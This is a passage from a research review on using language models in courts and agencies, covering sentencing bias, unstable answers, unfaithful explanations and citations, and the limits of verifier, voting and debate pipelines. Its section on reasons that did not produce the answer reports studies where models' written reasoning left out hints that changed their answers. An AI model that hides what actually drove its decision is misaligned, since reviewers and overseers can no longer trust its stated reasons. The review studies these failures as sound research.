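Two of the strongest effects came from the level of the court and the compulsory measures imposed on the defendant before trial. The design makes these effects hard to interpret. Higher courts try more serious crimes, so a model that adds months when the court changes may be relying on a pattern that usually holds. The name of the court still shouldn't lengthen a sentence, but this is a different fault from prejudice against the poor.

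Statistical significance also does not measure the size of an effect. The models' predictions missed the real sentence by an average of about 65 months, which makes them unfit for sentencing even without bias. Most were small or medium-sized models without extended reasoning, but neither a DeepSeek reasoning model nor the newer models in the sample were significantly fairer. The more accurate models were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to predict real sentences also learns the disparities in them. If so, a benchmark that scores models by their agreement with past judgments will reward some of the bias.

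More recent models look better on a simpler test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short scenarios from ten fields, including sentencing, lending and insurance claims, and asked them to choose between fixed options. Changing a name or other marker of identity flipped 2.2% of verdicts, while changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5%, so the researchers could not distinguish any effect of these markers from noise. Criminal justice was among the steadiest fields.

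This does not refute the Chinese results. A choice between two options hides small shifts: JudiFair counts a rise from 36 to 40 months as a change, but a model with only two options would recommend prison both times. The samples are also small. Each model was tested on about 100 identity swaps, ten of them in criminal justice, so a rate of 2% means two changed answers. When Basu and Chakraborty built 300 scenarios from real COMPAS records, GPT-5.2 changed its answer more often than the models had on the invented scenarios.

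Other details changed verdicts more often than identity did. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% of verdicts, and rewording a fact (for example, from "95% survived" to "5% died") flipped 5.0%. The worst results were in finance, where 22.6% of investment recommendations changed with the source's credentials. Credentials are sometimes relevant, though. A court may properly give more weight to an experienced expert witness than to a hobbyist, and it may be reasonable for an investor to trust a bank's analyst over an anonymous blog. The rewording results are harder to defend, because the two versions state the same fact.

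The order of the evidence can also affect a model's judgement. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating and one exonerating part. They ran 720 trials for each model and set of instructions. Reversing the two parts changed GPT-4o's ratings reliably and GPT-5.2's less reliably. Human participants in the original study, who included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, were also affected by the order and gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last. Instructing the models to act as a legal expert or deliberate carefully did not reliably remove the effect.

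In half the trials, the model also had to rate guilt after reading only the first part. This extra rating affected the final one, though not in the way it affected people. The result matters for pipeline design because many staged systems add a preliminary assessment, which can change the final judgement even when the evidence is the same.

### The same question, a different answer

Models sometimes change their answer to a legal question even when nothing in the case changes. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers then asked each of three models every question 20 times, with identical wording and the randomness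 setting at zero.

Over 20 attempts at each question, Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These figures are too low because 20 attempts can miss a rare answer. If a model gives its less common answer 1% of the time, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that it won't appear in 20 attempts. The causes are uncertain because the models are proprietary, but small differences in how servers order and round their arithmetic could change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

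A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same interests differently each time. This partly excuses the instability, since appeal judges had split on the same cases. The questions may also have been closer than the real disputes, because o1 was told to present both sides with equal strength. Even so, the losing party might have won if the model had been asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was later removed from the bench by the state's supreme court.

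Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over repeated answers, would hide the instability more than fix it. If a model favours one party in 70% of its answers, a majority vote over 21 answers would favour that party about 97% of the time, but the argument for that verdict would be no stronger. In this study, the models agreed with the actual court on only 46% to 54% of their answers, which is close to guessing.

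Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. In an earlier article, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that models could help courts read contracts. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi took five of their scenarios and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. He found that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model and how he extracted an answer from the model's output.

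*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used more scenarios and fewer phrasings. It started from a real dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom had asked language models what the word ordinarily means, reasoning that they had been trained on an enormous range of everyday English. The study gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, each with nine versions of the question. Some versions asked whether the policy covered the claimant, "yes or no", while others reversed the options or asked whether the model disagreed that the claimant was covered.

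In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one phrasing produced the opposite verdict. GPT-4 was the steadiest, but it gave the same verdict to at least eight of the nine phrasings in only 68 of the 138 scenarios. Some phrasings were convoluted, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which would confuse many people, and the human participants used for comparison saw only a simple version. Even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the models were unanimous on just 33% of the items.

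GPT-4's answers to the plainest version predicted the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, paint leaked from a sculptor's cracked bathtub and damaged her walls. GPT-4 answered with near certainty that insurance against a "flow of water" applied, but 17% of people agreed.

Most of these models had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test Newsom's idea that training on a great deal of English is enough. The experiment is therefore evidence against that idea, but we can infer little from it about a strong model from late 2026. The paper also warns that a party with an interest in the result can keep rewording the question and show the court only the answer it likes, and this risk does not depend on the model's age.

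In a more recent study with contrary results, *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and had readers predict it from the rest. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate of guessing, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, and different models with different instructions kept giving the same answer.

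The design answers an objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*, where Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) take the view that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They argue that no experiment can establish whether a model reads a contract correctly, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning. In this experiment, the parties had written down what they agreed. When they had agreed on something commercially unusual, the models' success rate fell to about 60%, still above every human group. The gaps that reach a court may also be harder than the artificial ones, since parties often leave a term out because they could not agree on it.

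### Models and judges on the same case

Whether a biased or unstable model is worse than a human judge depends on how judges behave. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision.

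Posner and Saran (2025) report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and even telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

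In their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, the task was to decide which state's law should apply to a passenger's injury in a friend's car. Some versions of the case supplied a rule, which ties the answer to a definite fact, and others supplied a standard, which requires the court to weigh several considerations. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the comparison group of 61 federal judges did not. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, adds that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

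This indifference to sympathy can be seen as a merit, because a claimant's benefits should not depend on whether the official likes her, and a system that ignores sympathy may ignore some prejudices as well. Posner views it less favourably. Students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. Experienced judges may depart from a rule because they see that it produces an injustice its drafters did not foresee. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they accept that where the law is a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the law allows.

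Much depends on whether the law gives the decision-maker that discretion. If a sentencing statute tells the court to consider remorse, a model that treats remorse as irrelevant has misapplied the statute. An official who waives the income limit in a benefits rule for a likeable applicant has also misapplied the law. But discretion also allows bias, because a judge who is free to show mercy to sympathetic defendants may find some kinds of defendant more sympathetic than others.

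The same distinction may explain why GPT-4o looks so steady here and so unsteady in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study. The law determines the answer in Posner and Saran's cases, whereas appeal judges had split on the questions that produced unstable answers. In JudiFair, the law allows a range of sentences, and a defendant's sex or wealth could change the result within it. This explanation is an inference across different models and countries. The comparison with judges is also small, with 31 judges spread over four versions, or about eight for each, and both of Posner and Saran's experiments vary a single case.

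### Reasons that did not produce the answer

In the same lecture, Posner gave another reason for doubting that AI will replace judges. A model can write plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for its decision. To test this, researchers change the case or the model's reasoning and see how its output changes.

In one method, the researcher asks a question with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A when the hint is present, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Another method alters the model's written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the final answer never changes, it probably did not depend on the written steps. A third method changes the fact the model cited as its reason, for example by having the ward buy a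 car instead of groceries.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to general multiple-choice questions and measured how often the models' reasoning mentioned them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not legal ones, so the percentages do not carry over to current legal AI systems. The experiment does show that a model can write pages of relevant reasoning and leave out what decided its answer.

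Basu and Chakraborty's more recent data show a related failure. Their 11 models produced 140 flips, each with a short rationale for both verdicts. A separate language model compared the rationales and found that in 20% of the flips each one implied the other. The model had given essentially the same reasons for opposite decisions, so those reasons cannot explain why the verdicts differed. In the other 80%, the rationale changed along with the verdict. Basu and Chakraborty call these flips "reasoned", but that label is too generous because a model that has switched sides because of a name can easily write a new rationale to fit the new verdict.

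A model's citations, like its explanations, can be unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correctness from faithfulness, which earlier work had often confused. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the source to make it. A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then attach a retrieved document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

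A lawyer who checks such a citation will find nothing wrong with it, but it becomes dangerous when the law changes. If a model answers from memory and cites the retrieved text without relying on it, giving it the new Article 9 of Japan's Civil Code may change the citation without changing the answer.

Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiments show how to test whether models rely on the text they are given. When they rewrote terms elsewhere in a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction the new wording implied, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. So the models were using the text, but Arbel and Hoffman estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

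A reviewable explanation is different from a faithful one, which states the actual cause of the decision. An explanation is reviewable if it lets a lawyer check the rule, the facts and the inference between them. Tying every claim to a source makes a pipeline's explanation more reviewable without making it more faithful. An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is unlawful, as it would be if a model wrote "I refused the claim because the applicant is Latino" and that was the cause.

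For a single case, it may be enough that the stated reasons can be reviewed. An appeal court checks whether those reasons support the decision, not whether they are what led the judge to it. Posner argues that the official justification for a human judgment often differs from how the judge reached it. An agency that wants to use one model on 10,000 claims also needs the stated reasons to have influenced the decision, because reasons that played no part in one decision will not predict the next. This is easier to test in a model than in a judge, because the agency can rerun a claim with one fact changed as often as it likes, whereas a judge would remember the first version.

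### Can a pipeline take the bias out?

The obvious remedy is to keep irrelevant details from the component that makes the decision. One component extracts the relevant facts from the file, and another decides on those facts alone. Basu and Chakraborty tested a version of this in which the language model filled in a fixed form, with entries such as credit score and debt ratio, and an ordinary program applied written rules to the form. A name could then affect the outcome only by changing what the model entered.

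The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped when the model decided directly and when it only filled in the form. Both columns combine changes of identity, credentials and wording.

| Model | Model decides | Model fills in form, program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

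Verdict flips became rarer for seven of the nine models, and the median reduction was 49%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had flipped only 1.3% of its verdicts, did not improve. GPT-5.2 flipped more often, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. A program that applies its rules perfectly will turn a small difference in the form into a different verdict.

This is good evidence that the design can make decisions steadier, but weak evidence that it reduces discrimination. Even before the researchers changed anything, the effect of swapping demographic identities was no larger than the noise, so the pipeline had little bias of this kind to remove.

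The results also varied by field. In hiring, no verdict flipped under the new design. In finance, the rates roughly halved, to about 10%. Education had been among the steadiest fields when models decided admissions directly, but with the form, 16.3% of its verdicts flipped on a change of wording and 12.2% on a change of credentials. The models tested were not quite the same in both conditions, but such a large rise suggests that the form created a problem. A model can simply copy a debt ratio, but it has to interpret an application to judge its strength, so the wording can influence the entry before the program processes it. Legal tests such as "daily necessities" or "well-founded fear" are closer to the admissions case. Basu and Chakraborty recommend fixed rules only where the criteria are well defined.

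Hiding personal attributes has a similar limit. *COFT* (2026), a method for making models' reasoning fairer, replaces words such as "Latino" with a neutral placeholder. It works best when the attribute is stated explicitly. Names, family roles and phrases that hint at wealth can give the same information, and the method needs a separate detector to find them. The component that extracts the facts also has to read the original file, with the attributes in it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests for bias at that earlier stage. It asks the model whether a summary or a legal issue is accurate, and checks whether the answer stays the same when only a party's protected attributes in the judgment are changed.

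Adding agents does not automatically make a system safer. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) studied groups of language models that graded other models' answers, which is not a legal task. Debate sharply increased the graders' biases after the first exchange, and later rounds did not reduce them. A final agent that wrote a new judgement based on the candidate judgements reduced bias substantially, but one that only picked the best candidate did about as well as a single grader.

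Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this question for courts and agencies. It would change a party's sex or ethnicity in real case files and compare a single model with a pipeline that extracts the facts and hides those attributes before a second model decides. It would also have to check that the pipeline's verdicts were still correct, because a system that refused every claim would be unaffected by the change but often wrong. Some decisions depend on the attribute, so the pipeline cannot hide it. For example, if a fact agent removes an asylum seeker's ethnicity from the file, it removes the basis of her claim that she was persecuted for it.

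## The theory of splitting a task and checking the parts

A legal answer usually depends on several steps, and one bad step can ruin it. Take six: read the file, frame the issue, find the rule, find its exceptions, apply them to the facts and draw the conclusion. If each step is right 95% of the time, all six have to be right, and the errors are independent, then the whole answer is right with a probability of

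0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

A system that is 95% reliable at each of six steps gets more than a quarter of its cases wrong. This is true whether a single model works through all the steps in one reply or six agents take one step each. Dividing the work helps only if an agent is more reliable when it does a single step, or if a verifier catches errors before later steps build on them.

### What a verifier adds on paper

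Let p be the chance that a step is right. A verifier may be unable to detect a share b of the errors, for instance because it would make the same mistakes itself. It catches and repairs a share c of the remaining errors. It may also wrongly flag a share f of the correct steps, and rewriting then spoils a share d of those. The table uses p = 0.95, c = 0.8, b = 0.5, f = 0.1 and d = 0.5.

| Case | Chance that a step ends up right | Value | All six steps right |
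|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | p | 0.95 | 73.5% |
| Verifier repairs 80% of errors | p + (1 − p)c | 0.99 | 94.1% |
| Half the errors are blind spots | p + (1 − p)(1 − b)c | 0.97 | 83.3% |
| No blind spots, but false alarms | p(1 − fd) + (1 − p)c | 0.9425 | 70.1% |

The second row shows what pipeline designers hope for, a fall in the error rate per step from 5% to 1%. Blind spots remove about half of that gain. The verifier in the last row catches four errors in five but makes the system worse overall. Out of 1,000 steps, it repairs 40 of the 50 wrong ones, but it also flags 95 of the 950 right ones and spoils about 48 of them.

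The table assumes that steps fail independently. If all six tend to fail together, for example because a file is illegible, the chance of getting every step right without a verifier is closer to 95% than to 73.5%, so a verifier can improve it less.

The arithmetic also gives no reason to check six times instead of once. A single check that caught and repaired 80% of wrong final answers would give 0.735 + 0.265 × 0.8 ≈ 94.7%, slightly more than checking every step. With the false alarms of the last row, it would give 91%, because correct work would have to pass only one check instead of six. Checking each step is better only if a verifier spots errors more reliably in a small claim than in a whole answer. That is plausible, since "Article 9 exempts daily necessities" is easier to check than a ten-page opinion, but it needs evidence for each kind of claim.

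### Errors that models share

Majority voting runs into the same difficulty with independence. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If the three always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the second and third votes add nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models shared more errors if they came from the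 same company, and also if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models agree on a "wrong" answer, so the true overlap may be somewhat smaller.

The overlap is at least as striking in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without search tools. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong, because the vote scored well above the models' average of about 75% and is a poor choice only for someone who already knows which model is best.

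Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verifier does much the same when it compares a claim with a passage. The number of effective votes in a panel of k models is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. A simulation in which the same models erred independently predicted that the majority would be right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

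Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors are readings that many people share. But the number of effective votes was also low, about two, when models had to pick the better of two responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available models that graded other models' answers gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders, and neither a different model family nor a different style of instruction removed the shared errors.

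A verifier misses the errors it shares with the model it checks, and this overlap is largest when a model checks its own work. Tsui tested 14 open models and found that they missed 64.5% of their own errors in a self-check, although they caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), adding the word "Wait" restored some of their ability to catch their own errors. The models therefore knew enough to correct their own text but often did not, which supports checking in a fresh context.

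A model checking its own answers can be right about most of them and still miss most of its errors, for example by approving nearly everything when most of the answers are correct. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and measured how much accuracy rose when they counted only the answers a verifier had accepted. The gain was largest when solver and verifier came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Self-checks added little partly because newer reasoning models already review their work as they write. Qwen3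 models did so in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 models.

Each additional check of the same kind helps less than the one before. Jiangang Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses a system that returns an answer only if every one of several checks accepts it. In his example, half the answers are right at the start, the checks accept every right answer, and each check lets through 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure is 95.3%. The figure is lower because of a selection effect, in which wrong answers that pass the first four checks tend to be ones that the fifth will also accept.

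If the checks share a complete blind spot, reliability has a ceiling. Let a be the share of answers that are right before checking, and b the share of wrong answers that no check can detect. However many checks the developer adds, the share of accepted answers that are right cannot exceed

a ÷ (a + (1 − a)b)

With a = 0.735 and b = 0.5, the ceiling is about 85%. This is a mathematical result that has been tested only on simulated data. Using it requires measuring b, which is hard because blind spots are by definition errors that the checks miss. The practical advice is still sound: a second source of evidence is more useful than a sixth opinion from the same model.

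### False alarms and harmful rewrites

By the formula in the table's last row, a verifier that rewrites what it flags improves a step only if

(1 − p)c > pfd

The left side is the share of steps the verifier repairs, and the right side is the share it spoils. With the numbers above, the verifier spoils more steps than it repairs once it flags more than 8.4% of correct steps. That threshold would be 40% if the steps were only 80% reliable, and 1.6% if they were 99% reliable. A verifier that improves the results of a weak model can therefore make those of a strong model worse.

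*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them and trying again without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains, but some had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which prevented the system from changing correct answers.

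That result is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models revise better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that, on average, revising their answers improved accuracy on every benchmark. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The study also compared revision only with giving a single answer, so it does not show whether revising is a better use of the extra computation than taking a vote among several answers.

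Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, followed what happened to right and wrong answers separately in 29 open models. The change in accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

which is the inequality above in another form. On yes-or-no reading questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. It still lost 1.1 points, because 89% of its answers had been right to begin with. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Instructions that pushed a model harder to change its answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

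Some pipelines check and rewrite repeatedly. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, calculate when to stop. If a rewrite turns a wrong answer right with probability α and a right answer wrong with probability β, another round helps only while the chance that the current answer is right is below

α ÷ (α + β)

In a stress test with a small model and deliberately mismatched prompts, five compulsory rewrites cut the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. In a favourable setting, five rewrites raised it from 74.0% to 87.5%. The collapse to 11.6% is weak evidence about how a sensible verifier would perform, because the system rewrote every answer regardless of the verifier's decision. When the system stopped rewriting as soon as most of the verifier's votes accepted the answer, 69.0% of answers were correct, about the same as with no rewriting. Real legal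 pipelines have had smaller losses of this kind. GANDR lost accuracy under a strict gate for rewrites, and L-MAD's performance declined over extra rounds of debate.

A developer can avoid harmful rewrites by sending flagged steps to a lawyer, but the lawyer then spends time on false alarms. With the numbers in the table, 100 steps contain five errors. The verifier flags four of them, along with between nine and ten correct steps, so only about 30% of its flags are genuine. This share falls as errors become rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of systems that look for false scholarly references, calculates the share of genuine flags when 2% of references are bad. It was about one in six for the most precise language model, and about one in 35 to 39 for the open models that raised the most false alarms. A lawyer who sees that many false alarms may stop checking flags carefully.

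### When checking is easier than producing

The values of c and f depend heavily on what the verifier has to check. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, have solutions that are hard to find but easy to test. Another example is the logic problem SAT, which asks for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding such a set may take an enormous search, but testing a proposed one only requires checking each condition in turn.

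Revision works well on such tasks. On SAT problems, the models Stav and colleagues tested corrected about two-thirds of their errors, and none changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most in mathematics and logic. Splitting a task helps even more when a program can test each part conclusively. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote code together with a proof that it was correct, and divided the proof into subgoals. Continuing one attempt was a better use of extra computation than starting another until the attempt had used about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the task in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls.

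A few legal claims are like this, such as the claim that a statute exists or that a passage contains the quoted words. Deciding whether a passage supports a paraphrase of it takes more judgement, and Kohli's panel shows how often models err together on such comparisons.

Other legal questions are as hard to check as to answer. Suppose a benefits office stops a family's payments for a year because a form arrived late, and a draft opinion calls this proportionate. Courts that apply a proportionality test commonly ask whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would have been enough, and whether the burden on the family is excessive. To check the draft's answer on milder measures, the verifier has to think of them itself, such as a warning or a short suspension. To check whether the burden is excessive, it has to weigh the same interests again. If it disagrees with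 the draft, there are two opinions and no statute that settles which is mistaken.

Claims that something does not exist are especially hard to check. A single overruling case disproves "no later court has overruled this decision", but confirming it requires a search of every later decision. A draft that leaves out an exception also makes a claim of this kind, because it implies that no exception applies.

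Manrique and colleagues sorted their short-answer questions by difficulty, from whether a norm exists, through precedents and exceptions, to balancing competing rights. The models were most reliable at the middle level. The lowest-level questions are easy for anyone with the official text, but these models had to answer from memory, and only about half of the norms they cited were correct. Checking whether a norm exists is therefore easy only for a verifier with access to the source.

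### What a split can lose

Each handover between agents can lose information. In an asylum case, a fact agent might write that the police detained the applicant twice and released her both times, but omit that the second release came only after she promised to inform on her party. An agent that later assesses the danger of her return needs that detail, because she broke the promise by fleeing. But the fact agent has little basis for including it, because the relevance of a fact depends on the legal rule, which another agent in this pipeline finds afterwards.

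Information theory states the general point as the data processing inequality. If an agent sees only a summary of the file, then

information in the summary about the right answer ≤ information in the file about the right answer

When one agent passes a summary of a file to another, the second agent cannot recover what the summary left out unless it goes back to the file. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue from this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single agent uses a fixed reasoning budget more efficiently than several agents, provided that it makes perfect use of its input. They found that single agents matched or beat teams with equal budgets on questions that require linking several facts. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent loses track of a long input, which matters in law because a case file can run to thousands of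 pages.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, tested how well agents pool information that no single agent holds in full. Five agents had to choose the right candidate out of four. They all received the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also received two of six private criteria, which favoured the right one. Together they had enough information to find the answer. A single model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time, but the five agents were right only 18.2% of the time after debating, which is worse than guessing. The agents all mentioned every private criterion they held in only 6% of cases. The main experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the puzzle is designed to mislead, so a drop this large should not be expected elsewhere. However, a larger reasoning model solved all 50 such puzzles with the full evidence and none when the evidence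 was split among agents.

Splitting an answer into claims for checking carries a similar risk. *CREDENCE* (2026) reviews systems that checked facts more accurately after breaking complex claims into sub-claims. But in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain the difference. Splitting improved the results when each sub-claim had its own evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every sub-claim changed little, and on one dataset poor sub-claims without evidence made the results clearly worse.

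The parts of a claim are also not guaranteed to mean the same as the whole. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion under which splitting a claim preserves its truth. For example, "the guardian may cancel unless the purchase was a daily necessity" can be split into "the guardian may cancel" and "the purchase was a daily necessity". The first piece is false as a general statement, even though the original sentence is true.

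### Debate and its cost

Debate keeps the task whole and gives every agent the same file, so it avoids most of these losses. But agents with the same evidence cannot add to it by exchanging messages. Debate can help them use the evidence better, but so can a longer chain of reasoning or a vote over more answers. A fair test therefore gives these alternatives as much computation as the debate.

In an early comparison using GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, Huang and colleagues found that a debate using nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, an agent that reads its peers' answers may move towards the right answer or away from it, and these movements cancel out on average. The expected belief in the right answer therefore stays the same from round to round, and the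 improvement over a single agent comes from the vote.

This result depends on a symmetry between each agent and its peers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a rival theory, in which debate can beat the initial vote under other conditions. In the experiments in *When Debate Helps* (2026), debates departed from the neutral prediction, and the gain was larger where the agents' first proposals left more room for improvement. Debate seems to be limited by whether any agent proposes the right answer.

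Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies to see how much the choice of single-model baseline affects the results. A team of agents had beaten one answer from a single model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could sample several answers and combine them. On average, the teams did 4.2 percentage points worse than single models that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so this average does not describe the whole field. One of the nine, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), found that debate gained 1.3 points over self-consistency with comparable computation, and that a design in which models build on one another's drafts gained 2.7. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team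 with a planner, an executor and a critic tied with a single agent, even when the team had two to three times the computation.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on general knowledge questions, debate and voting were about equally accurate. But the five debaters unanimously settled on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A lawyer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often by debate than by voting.

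The instructions to the debaters also matter. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of different models look for mistakes in other models' answers. The two models often erred on different items, so combining their views perfectly would have removed 18% to 77% of the stronger model's errors. When each had to defend an assigned side before a third model, as advocates do in court, they misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. The results were much worse than those of the stronger model alone. When the two had to reach agreement, the stronger model often gave up a correct view, and the pair did about as well as the average of its members.

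Chen and colleagues then told the debaters to supply missing evidence and to concede good points. This version beat a single model with the same budget, even when the single model's answer was chosen by a vote over several answers. The researchers credit the change of incentives, since a debater that aims only to win has no reason to help the other side, even when the other side is right. But the cooperative version also required debaters to quote their evidence, and a program checked that each quotation matched the source exactly. Some of the gain may have come from that check rather than from the cooperation.

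## Head-to-head trials of pipelines against a single model

Most comparisons between teams of agents and single models use mathematics or general knowledge questions. A smaller group of studies has run both on the same legal questions. Their results range from the pipeline finishing 11 points ahead of the single model to 7 points behind it, and much of that range depends on what the single model was given.

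### What has to be equal

Suppose a pipeline answers 80 of 100 legal questions correctly and a single model answers 70. The pipeline may have scored higher because it used a better underlying model, received more relevant passages, had clearer instructions or made ten times as many model calls. Researchers have to keep all four equal before they can attribute the lead to the division of work.

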